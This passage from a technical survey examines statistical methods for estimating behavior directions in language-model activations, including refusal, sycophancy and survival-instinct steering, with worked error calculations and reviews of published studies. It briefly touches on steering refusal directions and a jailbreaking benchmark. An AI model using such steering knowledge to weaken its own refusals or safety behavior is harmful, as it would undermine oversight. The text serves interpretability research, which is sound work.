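Each eigenvalue is the share of the variance along its direction that lies between slices, so it ranges from 0 to 1. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (2021) points out that class labels need no slicing, because each class is already a slice.

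The method relies on the linearity condition. Among texts that share the same k projections, the average activation along any other direction must be a linear function of those projections. For standardized activations, this means E[z | Pz] = Pz, where P projects onto the central subspace. Since the score depends on z only through Pz, averaging over texts with the same score gives

E[z | y] = E[Pz | y].

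The right-hand side lies in the central subspace, so with unlimited data the slice means do too, but they may not span all of it. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* (2017) notes that SIR uncovers "at least part of" the central subspace.

Normal and other elliptically symmetric distributions satisfy the linearity condition. *Unified Distributed Estimation Framework for Sufficient Dimension Reduction Based on Conditional Moments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites the view that the condition is mild because it holds approximately when there are many dimensions and few relevant directions. It can still fail for activations that cluster by topic or template. Suppose the score depends only on one coordinate, but a second coordinate tends to be large whenever the first is extreme in either direction. The slices with extreme scores then have a higher average on the second coordinate, and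 SIR returns it as a direction even though it adds nothing to the prediction.

### Why a yes/no label gives only one direction

The slice means, weighted by slice size, average to the overall mean, which is zero after standardization:

p₁m₁ + … + p_H m_H = 0.

Each slice mean is therefore a linear combination of the others, so the H slice means span at most H − 1 dimensions and M has at most H − 1 nonzero eigenvalues.

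With a yes/no label there are two slices. If a share π of the texts shows the behavior, the slice means are (1 − π)Σ_T^(−1/2)δ and −πΣ_T^(−1/2)δ. They lie on a single line, and step 5 turns it into Σ_T⁻¹δ. The total covariance Σ_T equals Σ_W + π(1 − π)δδᵀ, so by the Sherman–Morrison formula

Σ_T⁻¹δ = Σ_W⁻¹δ / (1 + π(1 − π)δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ).

The denominator is a single number, so this is the LDA direction. The algebra still works after adding the same ridge λI to both covariance matrices, so regularized SIR with a yes/no label is regularized LDA.

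The other 4,095 eigenvalues are zero, so any perpendicular directions can serve as their eigenvectors. Software will still return a second component if requested, but rounding error determines its direction. Using more slices makes this worse. If code sorts yes/no labels and cuts the texts into ten equal slices without accounting for ties, it will separate texts with the same label by their order in the file. It could then return nine directions, of which at least eight would reflect noise or, if the file is sorted by topic, differences in topic.

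### Three levels and two directions

A judge who sorts replies into three levels can reveal a second direction. Suppose a third of the replies comply with a request, a third comply partly and a third refuse, with these slice means in the first two standardized coordinates:

| Level | Slice mean |
|---|---|
| Complies | (−1, −0.5) |
| Partly complies | (0, 1) |
| Refuses | (1, −0.5) |

The means average to zero, and M is diag(2/3, 1/2). The first direction separates refusing from complying, and the second separates partial compliance from both extremes. Three levels don't always give a second direction. If partial compliance had been halfway between the extremes, at (0, 0) with the others at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the second eigenvalue would have been zero.

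A yes/no label would mix the two directions. Counting partial compliance as refusal gives the direction (1, 0.5), and counting it as compliance gives (1, −0.5). Their cosine is only 0.60, although each is the exact LDA direction for its label. Together they span the plane that SIR finds. *Tail inverse regression for dimension reduction with extreme response* (2021) describes a version of SIR built on this idea. It averages over every possible cutoff, so there is no need to choose H.

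Scores can also come from the model, such as the decision margin Sharma and colleagues used to rank components. Because a margin is continuous, the researcher can choose any number of slices.

In a finite sample, noise makes the slice means span all H − 1 dimensions, so a nonzero second eigenvalue is not evidence of a second direction. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic and Uncertainty-Aware Dimensionality Reduction in Supervised Learning*, choose the number of directions by testing how well they predict held-out data. They add one direction at a time and stop when the predictions are no longer significantly worse than those from the largest subspace considered. The significance level limits the chance of keeping too many directions. With log loss, the method estimates the dimension of the central subspace. With squared error, it can stop earlier, once the directions are enough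 to predict the average score.

### Subspaces from class averages

Multi-class LDA has the same limit. It finds directions with large variance between classes relative to the variance within them, and G class averages differ from their overall average in at most G − 1 dimensions, so eleven kinds of refusal could give at most ten directions. *Semi-supervised Embedding Learning for High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2020) presents SIR as the same kind of eigenvalue problem as LDA. If the slices are the classes, the two methods return the same directions in the same order, and an LDA eigenvalue of λ becomes λ/(1 + λ) in SIR.

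The weights of a linear probe yield a similarly limited number of directions. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) applies SVD to these weights and notes that their rank cannot exceed the number of classes, K. For a softmax classifier, at most K − 1 independent directions affect the predictions, because adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the predictions unchanged.

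The same limit explains why Punglia and colleagues got at most ten directions from their eleven language averages. They used 7,500 competition problems, but more problems would not have raised the maximum number of directions. They tested the directions on a separate set of grade-school problems. At the middle layers where they did worst, the ten directions captured 24.0 to 44.8% of the squared length of the differences between translations, depending on the model.

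The limit does not apply to DIFFPCA because it keeps a separate set of vectors for each problem. One problem's eleven centered translations span at most ten dimensions, but another problem's can span different ones. But with only ten components, DIFFPCA did little better, at 29.6 to 46.2%.

The ten directions also depend on the data set. After they were removed, logistic classifiers trained on the grade-school problems could still identify the language. A logistic classifier learns nothing when all the class averages are equal, so the averages for the grade-school problems must still have differed outside the removed subspace.

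Using all ten directions did not give the best control either. Punglia and colleagues compared 37 ways of editing the activations of Qwen2.5 7B as it solved the grade-school problems. Without edits, 62.6% of its answers were both correct and in the right language. An edit along one direction raised this to 64.2%. A half-strength edit along all ten produced more correct answers overall, but the model switched language so often that only 53.8% met both conditions.

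### Scores that depend on a square

SIR misses a direction if the score depends only on how far the activation is from the middle along it. Suppose a judge rates how well calibrated a reply is, and x is a standardized coordinate for confidence. Overconfident and overcautious replies both get low marks, so the score depends on x². Every slice contains as many positive values of x as negative ones, so every slice mean is zero. *Tail inverse regression* calls this failure the "SIR pathology". The mean difference and LDA fail for the same reason.

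The variance of x still differs between slices. If x is standard normal and the judge labels the better half of the replies "calibrated", the variance is 0.14 in that half and 1.86 in the other.

Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE), which Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg proposed in 1991, uses this difference. It computes the covariance matrix C_h of the standardized activations in each slice and takes the leading eigenvectors of

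p₁(I − C₁)² + … + p_H(I − C_H)².

An irrelevant direction has variance 1 in every slice and contributes zero. In the example, the confidence direction contributes 0.73. According to *Bayesian inverse regression for dimension reduction with small datasets* (2019), SAVE needs the linearity condition and also requires the variance of the activations to be the same for all values of the k projections. Normally distributed activations satisfy both conditions.

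Directional regression, a later method by Bing Li and Shaoli Wang, compares pairs of texts. The average squared difference between two standardized activations along an irrelevant direction is 2, whichever slices the texts come from. In the calibration example, this average is 0.29 for two calibrated replies and 3.71 for two uncalibrated ones. A difference between slice means also moves the average away from 2, so directional regression can find the directions that SIR finds.

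Neither method has the H − 1 limit, because the difference between two covariance matrices can have any rank. So even a yes/no label can, in principle, give several directions.

A drawback of using covariance matrices is that they take far more data to estimate than averages. Splitting 200 texts into four equal slices leaves 50 texts per slice. In 4,096 dimensions, pure noise with a true variance of 1 in every direction would then have a largest sample variance of about 101 within a slice. In the calibration example, PCA of the uncalibrated half alone would need more than about 5,600 texts in that half to detect the confidence direction.

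SAVE also needs larger slices than SIR. *Asymptotics for sliced average variance estimation* (2007) shows that, in a fixed number of dimensions, SIR's error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n even with two texts per slice. SAVE behaves quite differently when the score is continuous, but reaches the same rate when the label takes only a few values. Researchers using SAVE should therefore prefer a few large slices.

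*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* uses another way to capture differences that don't appear in average activations. It maps activations into a larger set of random nonlinear features and takes the mean difference there. The average of a nonlinear feature such as x² can change even when the average of x does not. The paper reports better steering than existing methods on jailbreaking, truthfulness and multiple-choice questions.

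### 200 texts in 4,096 dimensions

SIR works well when texts greatly outnumber dimensions. *A Tutorial on Dimensionless Learning* (Gan and Xie, 2025) applied it to 100 simulated measurements of three variables, of which only one combination affected the outcome. The first SIR direction accounted for 98.7% of the eigenvalue total, so the single combination was easy to see.

Lin, Zhao and Liu (2015), in *On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions*, prove that SIR converges to the central subspace if and only if the dimension ratio d/n goes to zero. If the ratio stays fixed, the expected angle between the estimated and true directions stays above some positive value, however large n becomes. Their proof of this failure uses independent coordinates of variance 1 and does not estimate the covariance matrix, so noise in the slice averages alone is enough to cause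 the failure.

They illustrate the result with a score equal to one coordinate plus noise of the same variance. With 200 texts in 4,096 dimensions, splitting such scores at the median and taking the mean difference would give a cosine of only 0.12 with the true direction, compared with 0.15 for weighting each text by its score. Because splitting at the median loses information, it would need about 57% more texts to match the weighted average. SIR with ten slices would probably do worse than either, because it also has to estimate how to weight the slices. The signal adds at most 0.5 to an eigenvalue of the slice means' covariance matrix, while noise alone produces eigenvalues around 20.

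An inconsistent estimator can still be useful. The mean difference also fails to converge when the ratio of dimension to sample size is fixed, yet with 100 unrelated texts per class and a δ of length 10, its cosine with δ is 0.74. The signal in Lin and colleagues' example is much weaker, because no direction has more total variance than any other.

A graded version of the running example shows how much harder the second direction is to estimate. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in every direction, so no standardization is needed, and the three levels of refusal have means (−5, −1), (0, 2) and (5, −1). The table gives the cosine between each estimated difference and the true one.

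| Texts per level | Refuses minus complies | Partly complies minus the average of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 2,900 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

About 200 texts in total give a usable estimate of the first direction but a poor estimate of the second. Estimating the second direction with a cosine of 0.9 takes about 8,700 texts.

Huang, Tian and Lin (2023), in *On the Structural Dimension of Sliced Inverse Regression*, explain why SIR often does poorly when the central subspace has more than four dimensions. They model the unknown function f as a random smooth function and prove that the weakest relevant eigenvalue usually shrinks exponentially as the subspace's dimension k grows. The number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to kd times an exponential function of k. Using more slices can increase the number of directions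 SIR can find, but the later ones remain hard to estimate.

#### Standardizing with too few texts

Like LDA, SIR needs a shrunken covariance matrix when dimensions outnumber texts, because the sample covariance matrix can't be inverted. Using the pseudo-inverse instead produces a meaningless result. If 200 activations are linearly independent, standardizing them with the pseudo-inverse puts every pair of texts at the same distance. All H − 1 eigenvalues then equal exactly 1, even for shuffled labels.

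Σ_T doesn't depend on labels, so it can be estimated from a large collection of unlabeled texts, but doing so can make the estimated direction less accurate. In the example with δ of length 10 and 100 texts per class, the total variance is 26 along δ and 1 in every other direction. Multiplying the estimated mean difference by the exact Σ_T⁻¹ divides the signal by 26 but leaves almost all of the noise, and the cosine with δ falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The within-class covariance avoids this problem because it excludes the variance that the behavior creates.

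#### Sparse versions

SIR can work with more dimensions than texts if only a few coordinates matter. Lin and colleagues' 2015 method keeps the coordinates whose averages vary most between slices and runs SIR on those. Their later method, Lasso-SIR, finds the leading eigenvectors of the slice means and then fits a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. In *Sparse Sliced Inverse Regression Via Lasso* (Lin, Zhao and Liu, 2016), they prove that its error is of order

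s log(d)/(nλ),

where s is the number of relevant coordinates and λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the covariance of the average activations at each score. With 200 texts, 4,096 dimensions and λ = 0.5, this is about 0.08 per relevant coordinate, so the guarantee becomes weak at around a dozen.

A behavior direction in the residual stream probably involves many more coordinates than that. If a δ of length 10 were spread evenly over all 4,096, the classes would differ by 0.16 in each coordinate. With 100 texts per class, the noise in each difference would have a standard deviation of 0.14, so choosing the coordinates with the largest differences would discard much of the signal. Sparsity might be a better assumption for the features of a sparse autoencoder.

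No one appears to have published a test of sliced inverse regression on language model activations. The most similar work is *BoRP* (2026), which uses a model's activations to predict human ratings of chat sessions on a scale from 1 to 5. It uses partial least squares, whose first direction is the average of the activations, each weighted by how far its score is above or below the average. For yes/no labels, this direction is the mean difference. Middling scores were so common in the 700 training sessions that *BoRP* had to sample them less often and extreme scores more often. SIR would have the same problem, because M gives little weight to rare scores.

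### Average gradient outer products

A newer way to estimate these directions starts by predicting the score from the activation, usually with a nonlinear model f. The gradient ∇f(h) shows which small change in h would raise the prediction fastest. Averaging the outer products of the gradients over the texts gives the average gradient outer product (AGOP):

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ)∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ.

If the true average score depends on h only through k projections, its gradient always lies in the span of those k directions. The leading eigenvectors of the AGOP therefore recover the central mean subspace when f is accurate. This doesn't require the linearity condition, and it works even when the score is symmetric. For example, if the score is x² and x has mean 0 and variance 1, the gradient 2x averages to 0 but its square averages to 4, so the AGOP still detects the direction.

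The AGOP also isn't limited to H − 1 directions, but with yes/no labels, finding a second direction requires a predictor whose gradient changes direction across inputs. The gradient of a logistic regression always points along its weight vector, so its AGOP has only one nonzero eigenvalue.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used recursive feature machines to find AGOP directions in language models. The method repeats two steps:

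1. Predict the label with kernel ridge regression, which treats texts with similar activations as likely to have similar labels.
2. Compute the AGOP and use it to redefine similarity, so that differences along influential directions count more.

*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a single round can find the right subspace before its predictions are accurate. The number of examples required depends on p, the lowest degree at which the target function's polynomial terms up to that degree involve every relevant direction. In d dimensions, the theorem needs between dᵖ and dᵖ⁺¹ examples. With 4,096 dimensions, that is more than 4,096 examples if the linear terms are enough, and more than 16.8 million if some direction appears only in products of two coordinates. The theorem assumes independent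 coordinates equal to 1 or −1, so we can conclude little from it about real activations, and it offers no guarantee for a few hundred texts.

Beaglehole and colleagues used as few as 64 labeled prompts per concept. For detection, they projected each layer's activations onto the directions found at that layer, then combined the scores across layers. The table compares AGOP directions with linear regression directions in Llama 3.1 8B. In both cases, the scores were combined across layers using linear regression.

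| Data set | What it tests | F1, linear regression | F1, AGOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Hallucination | 0.931 | 0.938 |
| HaluEval, general | Hallucination | 0.711 | 0.721 |
| FAVA | Hallucination | 0.620 | 0.652 |
| HaluEval-Wild | Type of query likely to cause hallucination | 0.619 | 0.619 |
| AgentHarm | Harmful requests | 0.798 | 0.815 |
| ToxicChat | Toxicity | 0.687 | 0.645 |
| TruthGen | Truthfulness | 0.884 | 0.890 |

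AGOP did slightly better on five of the seven, but clearly worse on toxicity. The gain on FAVA is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 0.05. AGOP can supply several directions per layer, which may account for part of any gain.

For steering, Beaglehole and colleagues used only the leading AGOP eigenvector at each layer. This eigenvector received the best ratings overall when they steered models to translate Python programs into JavaScript, while PCA produced no valid translations. On translation between human languages, all five methods they compared did about equally well. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) and *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* also keep only the leading eigenvector, so these experiments do not test whether AGOP finds useful additional directions.

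Beaglehole and colleagues also learned a direction from graded labels. They gave two models Amazon reviews of appliances and trained the predictor on the customers' ratings, from 1 to 5. They asked each model to review an average version of 100 items while steering it along the leading eigenvector. Changing the steering strength moved the ratings in the generated reviews across the scale, including to moderately positive and moderately negative values. Linear regression can also learn from ratings, so the result is stronger evidence for using graded labels than for using a nonlinear predictor.

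## Errors in the choice of examples that more data will not remove

Adding texts makes an estimate of the shift δ more precise, but δ includes every systematic difference between the classes, whether or not the researcher intended it. If the refused prompts in a contrast set are more formal than the answered ones, the direction will still reflect that difference in formality no matter how many such prompts the researcher adds.

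### Why agreement can rise while accuracy stalls

Split the shift into two parts, δ = b + g, where b is the effect of the behavior and g is the effect of a confound. If the two are perpendicular, the error law becomes

cos²(D̄, b) ≈ ‖b‖² / (‖b‖² + ‖g‖² + tr(Σ)/n).

Only the last term shrinks as n grows. Suppose b and g both have length 10 in the running example:

| Pairs | Cosine with b | Split-half agreement |
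|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Agreement between the two halves approaches 1 because both contain the same confound. Adding pairs helps little once the noise term tr(Σ)/n falls below ‖g‖², which happens at 41 pairs when the confound g has length 10 and at 164 pairs when it has length 5. With 200 pairs, a confound half as long as the behavior's effect adds more error than sampling noise does.

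### Several contrasts that all count as refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* sorts prompts by whether they are harmful and whether the model refused them. The usual refusal direction is the average activation for harmful prompts that the model refused, minus the average for benign prompts that it answered. The researchers computed this direction in Gemma 2 9B from almost 20,000 prompts, then recomputed it from each of 100 small samples with 32 prompts per class. These 100 directions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the original, and none was below 0.90, though a summary table in the paper gives the average as 0.92. By the error law, R is only about 3, so 32 prompts per class leave little sampling noise.

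The usual contrast varies harm and refusal together. When the researchers used only benign prompts, subtracting activations on those the model answered from activations on those it refused, the resulting direction had a cosine of 0.10 with the same reference. Noise cannot explain a value this low, because repeated estimates of the benign-only direction had a cosine of 0.77 with each other, so noise alone would lower the cosine with an exact reference only to about √0.77, or 0.88. Comparing refused and answered prompts that were all harmful gave a direction with a cosine of 0.47 with the direction from the usual contrast.

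The researchers conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and benign prompts, rather than a general refusal axis. The benign-only contrast isn't a clean measure of refusal either. The model probably refuses the benign prompts that look dangerous, so apparent danger still differs between the refused and answered prompts.

The source of the prompts can change the estimated direction even when the labels stay the same. XSTest is a benchmark whose benign prompts, such as a question about how to "annihilate" bed bugs, resemble unsafe ones. A reference direction computed from XSTest's refused harmful prompts and answered benign prompts had an average cosine of 0.70 with directions from the original pool.

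#### Eleven categories with a shared comparison group

The paper's 11 refusal categories include hate speech, incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as human. Cosines between the directions for different categories ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, while directions from repeated samples of one category usually had cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. Some categories had only about 50 prompts, so samples of 32 had to overlap, which inflates their agreement.

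For nine of the categories, the refused prompts came from one of two data sets and the benign prompts from a third. Any difference in style between the refused and benign data sets is therefore part of the direction, and that difference recurs in every sample.

Nearly all the categories also shared the same benign prompts, which makes their directions look more alike. If the averages for two categories and for the benign prompts were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two category directions would have a cosine of 0.5. The paper describes cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, so these are weak evidence that two kinds of refusal have anything in common beyond differing from the benign prompts.

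Topic is another possible confound. The researchers found that every category covered many subjects, and that politics and law appeared in all 11, so categories and topics do not match one to one. But the proportion of each topic could still differ between categories.

Another experiment tests the role of topic more directly. A language model rewrote the 32 refused prompts used to compute a direction, keeping their subjects but inviting a different kind of refusal. The researchers then computed a new direction from the rewritten prompts and used it to steer Gemma on 50 harmful prompts. When safety prompts were rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering raised the number of refusals citing the model's nature or limits from 6 to 26. In the other five rewrites, steering changed the number of refusals giving the intended reason by between −3 and +7. The researchers conclude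 that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. The one large change supports this, but the other five are too small to add much support.

### Matched pairs and balanced topics

Subtracting within matched pairs removes whatever the two texts share but leaves any property that changes along with the behavior. For example, two replies to the same question share a topic, but the sycophantic one may also be warmer in tone. The researcher has to vary tone independently by including cold sycophantic replies and warm honest ones.

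Balancing does the same for unpaired texts. Suppose a topic shifts the average activation by t, and it makes up a share p₁ of the texts with the behavior and p₀ of those without it. The mean difference then contains

(p₁ − p₀)t.

If the topic appears in 90% of one set of examples and 50% of the other, and t has length 20, the confound has length 8, nearly as long as the δ in the running example. Equal shares remove the confound, even if the topic has a large effect on the activations.

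A researcher who cannot collect new texts can compute a mean difference within each topic and average the results. This works if every topic includes texts from both classes, but it adds noise. For example, if each class has 100 texts, split 90/10 between two topics in one class and 50/50 in the other, giving both topics equal weight raises the noise variance by 89% compared with the ordinary mean difference. Giving more weight to the topic with the more precise difference reduces this increase to 24%, but if the behavior's effect differs between the topics, the average then mostly reflects the effect in that topic.

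### Behaviors that depend on a combination

Some behaviors occur only when two conditions hold together, so a contrast that changes both also picks up their separate effects. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026), a study of models that read images and text, gives the example of a user who asks for the warmest spot to put their hands and attaches a picture of a fire. The prompt and the picture are each harmless alone.

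Lee and colleagues compare four combinations, pairing a risky or neutral image with a risky or neutral prompt. They apply the method to how strongly a model prefers refusing, but the algebra is the same for average activations. Let f₁ be the effect of the risky image, f₂ the effect of the risky prompt and x the extra effect of their combination:

| | Neutral prompt | Risky prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral image | μ₀₀ = m | μ₀₁ = m + f₂ |
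| Risky image | μ₁₀ = m + f₁ | μ₁₁ = m + f₁ + f₂ + x |

The difference-in-differences contrast isolates the last term:

x = μ₁₁ − μ₁₀ − μ₀₁ + μ₀₀.

Subtracting the average of the three harmless combinations from the harmful one would instead give x + ⅔(f₁ + f₂).

The contrast needs more data than an ordinary mean difference because it combines the noise of four averages instead of two. For the same total number of texts, its noise variance is four times as large. With 400 unrelated texts in 4,096 dimensions, noise of variance 1 in each dimension and an effect of length 10, the cosine between the estimated and true directions would be 0.62, compared with 0.84 for an ordinary mean difference.

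Difference-in-differences can also introduce a confound. Sycophancy involves agreeing with a user who is wrong, so a researcher might take the difference between agreeing and disagreeing replies when the user is wrong, and subtract the same difference when the user is right. This cancels only effects that are the same in both cases, such as the effect of agreement. Agreeing with a wrong user produces a false reply, and so does disagreeing with a right one, so the contrast contains twice the effect of falsehood.

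For detection, a researcher can instead use the three harmless combinations as negative examples and correct for covariance. Lee and colleagues tested how well different directions separated harmful combinations from harmless ones in one 7-billion-parameter model. LDA, logistic regression and mass-mean probing all reached an AUROC of 1.00. The difference of means reached 0.83 and the top four principal components reached 0.80. Random directions averaged 0.68.

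The separate effects f₁ and f₂ could explain this gap. They vary among the harmless combinations, so they add to the within-class covariance, which makes LDA give them less weight, while the mean difference keeps them in full. Lee and colleagues presumably used the version of mass-mean probing that corrects for covariance, since the plain version is also a difference of means.

### Contrastive covariance steering

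These designs require the researcher to know what the confound is. Contrastive covariance steering tries to find confounds automatically by looking at other behaviors. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, assume that if activations for many unrelated concepts vary along some direction, that direction probably reflects topic or style. Their method needs a label for the concept in each text, but no labels for topic:

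1. Compute the average activation μ_c for every class c, and average these to get the grand mean μ_G.
2. Find the target's displacement from the grand mean, δ_t = μ_t − μ_G. This points from the average of the other classes toward the target, so it excludes anything common to all the classes.
3. For each class, compute the scatter S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ. This combines the variation within the class with its own displacement from the grand mean.
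4. Subtract r times the average scatter of the other classes from the target's scatter: A_t = S_t − r × average of S_c over c ≠ t.
5. Take the k eigenvectors of A_t with the largest eigenvalues.
6. Project δ_t onto their span to get the steering direction.

Whitening would shrink high-variance directions gradually, whereas this projection discards everything outside the k-dimensional subspace.

In a two-dimensional example, let the first axis be the concept and the second the topic. Suppose δ_t = (3, 2), the variances within the target class are 1 and 9, and the average scatter of the other classes is diag(1, 25). The displacement is 34° from the concept axis. With k = 1, the projected direction depends on r:

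| r | Angle from the concept axis |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52° |
| 1 | 15° |
| 3 | 5° |

Setting r = 0 subtracts nothing, and the result is the leading component of the target's own scatter, which is worse than not projecting.

#### The planted-topic test

Xenos and colleagues tested the method on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark whose score combines ratings of concept expression, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2. They grouped the instructions into five topics and built two data sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

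| Direction | Score with skewed topics | Cosine with the topic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement from the grand mean, unprojected | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Displacement with the known topic direction removed | 0.583 | 0 |

With the natural mix, the unprojected direction scored 0.565, so the skew cut its score by 46%. The cosine of 0.849 means 72% of its squared length lay along the topic direction. The projected direction kept 88% of its score from the natural mix. Removing the known topic direction worked slightly better, so a researcher who can identify the confound should remove it directly.

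The test suits the method because the planted topic also occurs among the other concepts. A confound that occurred only in the target class would increase that class's scatter but not the others', so the projection would favor it. In the two-dimensional example, if the other classes had a scatter of 1 along the topic axis instead of 25, setting r = 1 would increase the angle between the direction and the concept from 34° to 52°.

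#### When the projection removes real signal

The method needs several classes. With only two, their displacements are equal and opposite, and the matrix becomes

A_t = Σ_t − rΣ_c + (1 − r)δ_tδ_tᵀ.

At r = 1 the shift between the classes disappears from the matrix, so only differences in covariance determine the subspace. At larger r the method avoids the shift. With G classes, the penalty on the target's displacement is at least r/(G − 1)² of its squared length. For 11 classes this minimum is only 0.01r, but the penalty can be much larger if some of the other classes are related to the target. A direction for anger would lose part of its signal if the other classes included contempt and disgust.

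Xenos and colleagues varied the number of other concepts on AxBench. The average score was 0.811 with 10 concepts, peaked at 0.814 with 20, and fell with 50. They suggest that a larger pool may add noise or correlated concepts.

The projection can also lose signal when there are few texts. The displacement enters the target's scatter as δ_tδ_tᵀ, so the eigenvectors have the same detection threshold as uncentered PCA. With 100 target texts in 4,096 dimensions and noise of variance 1, that threshold is a length of about 2.5. The projection loses most of any shorter displacement, while the unprojected version keeps some of the signal. Xenos and colleagues also warn that the scatter estimates need enough texts per concept.

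The settings k and r must also suit the concept. Xenos and colleagues chose them for each concept by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts, considering values of k up to 32. The selected values of r ranged from 0 to 300. For a few concepts the best r was 0, which means that subtracting the other classes did not help. Using k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept lowered the AxBench score by 0.14 to 0.19, from about 0.8. They also chose the steering strength that scored highest, without holding out any prompts, so the tuned results are somewhat optimistic. Applying the method to a new behavior requires scored outputs for tuning as well as the texts used to estimate the direction.

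For about a third of the AxBench concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, the selected k was 1. Projecting the displacement onto a single eigenvector always gives a vector along that eigenvector, so in these cases the displacement affects the direction only through the scatter matrix and the sign.

### Filtering with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can also split a direction into parts so that only some are kept. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders* passes each activation through an autoencoder and keeps the k features whose average values differ most between the classes. It converts these features back into an activation, adds the part of the original activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and computes the mean difference as usual.

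Filtering features by how much they differ between the classes can reduce sampling noise, but it does not remove confounds. A feature that tracks formality will pass the filter if formality differs between the classes, and a larger difference makes this more certain. The part of the activations that the features do not reconstruct can also contain confounds, and the filter is not applied to it.

The gains were modest even for steering on the concepts the paper chose. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B on 50 prompts per concept, and measured how much steering raised the share of outputs that showed the intended behavior:

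| Concept | Mean difference | Filtered, range over four values of k |
|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 38% | 36–46% |
| Refusal | 34% | 26–32% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 20–26% |
| Survival instinct | 14% | 18–22% |
| Myopic reward | 2% | 4–10% |
| Corrigibility | 14% | 10–18% |

The paper emphasizes the best k for each concept, which favors the filter because the best of four noisy results tends to be too high. Averaged over all six concepts and all four values of k, the filter raised the success rate from 19.7% to 21.8%. For linear probes, it lowered the average from 17.3% to 14.1%. With 50 prompts, a single rate near 20% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so most of the differences for individual concepts could be due to chance.

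An autoencoder would be more useful against bias if a researcher could identify and discard the selected features that represent topic or style, but this requires each feature to have one clear meaning. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, GPT-4 labeled refusal features from the prompts that activated them most. It described one feature as requests with missing input when given all the data, but as requests for malware and doxxing when given only the crime prompts. The difference may come from the labeling rather than the feature, but a researcher still could not safely classify this feature as signal or confound.

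### The error floor for direct estimation

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, argue that estimating a safety subspace directly from activations has an error that no amount of data can remove. In their model, k features differ between safe and unsafe texts, where k is at least 2, and the directions of these features span the true subspace. They measure error by subtracting the projection matrix for the true subspace from the one for the estimate, and taking the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Their theorem says that the mean difference has an error of exactly

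√(k − 1),

while the error of a subspace built from autoencoder features can be as small as desired if the autoencoder is good enough.

The floor exists because the direct method returns only one vector. A line inside a k-dimensional subspace misses k − 1 dimensions, and each adds 1 to the squared error. A single vector built from autoencoder features would have the same floor. A direct method that returns several vectors, such as one mean difference for each type of unsafe text, could avoid it. The theorem therefore compares one vector with several, and is not evidence that estimating a direction from activations is worse than estimating it from autoencoder features.

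Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to safety features being entangled with unrelated concepts. But their first assumption is that every other feature has the same average in both classes, which rules out confounds, the kind of entanglement that would bias the mean difference. Under this assumption, the mean difference lies entirely inside the true subspace given unlimited data.

If the assumption fails, more data will not remove all of the autoencoder method's error either. Suppose the method finds all k true directions but also selects q unrelated features because they differ enough between the classes. If the directions of those features are perpendicular to the true subspace, the error is √q. Four such features would give an error of 2, which is also the error of the mean difference when k is 5.

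The second assumption is that each concept activates its own autoencoder feature, with little interference from others, and that the feature's direction is within a distance ν of the true one. When the true directions are perpendicular and of length 1, the guaranteed error is at most

2ν√k / (1 − ν√k).

For 16 dimensions, this bound is lower than the mean difference's floor of 3.87 only if ν is below about 0.165, which requires each feature's direction to have a cosine of at least 0.986 with the true direction. Reducing the guaranteed error to 0.5 would require a cosine of about 0.999. Less accurate features might still give a useful subspace, but the theorem would not guarantee it because its bound covers the worst case.

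## Testing estimators by detection and by steering

In the running example, the cosine with δ measures how good an estimate is. In a real model nobody knows δ, or which part of it belongs to the behavior, so researchers judge an estimate by how well it detects the behavior in new texts or steers the model. They can also compare estimators in an artificial setting where they planted the direction themselves. These tests can rank the same estimators differently.

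### What each test can show

Accurate detection on held-out texts shows that scores along a direction carry information about the label. Many different directions can detect the same label accurately. Galeone and colleagues found two that separated questions about invented entities from questions about real ones almost perfectly, although the cosine between them was only 0.11.

The information a probe detects may also come from the wording of the texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore compared probes on Qwen3 1.7B with classifiers that use only features of the question. Many of the 784 questions concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff. The text classifiers identified those questions with 94 to 95% accuracy, so the probe's 98% is weak evidence about the model's internal state. The probe outperformed the text classifiers more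 clearly, by 7.4 percentage points, in predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. In predicting whether an answer would be correct, its advantage was at most 3 points, within the variation between test folds.

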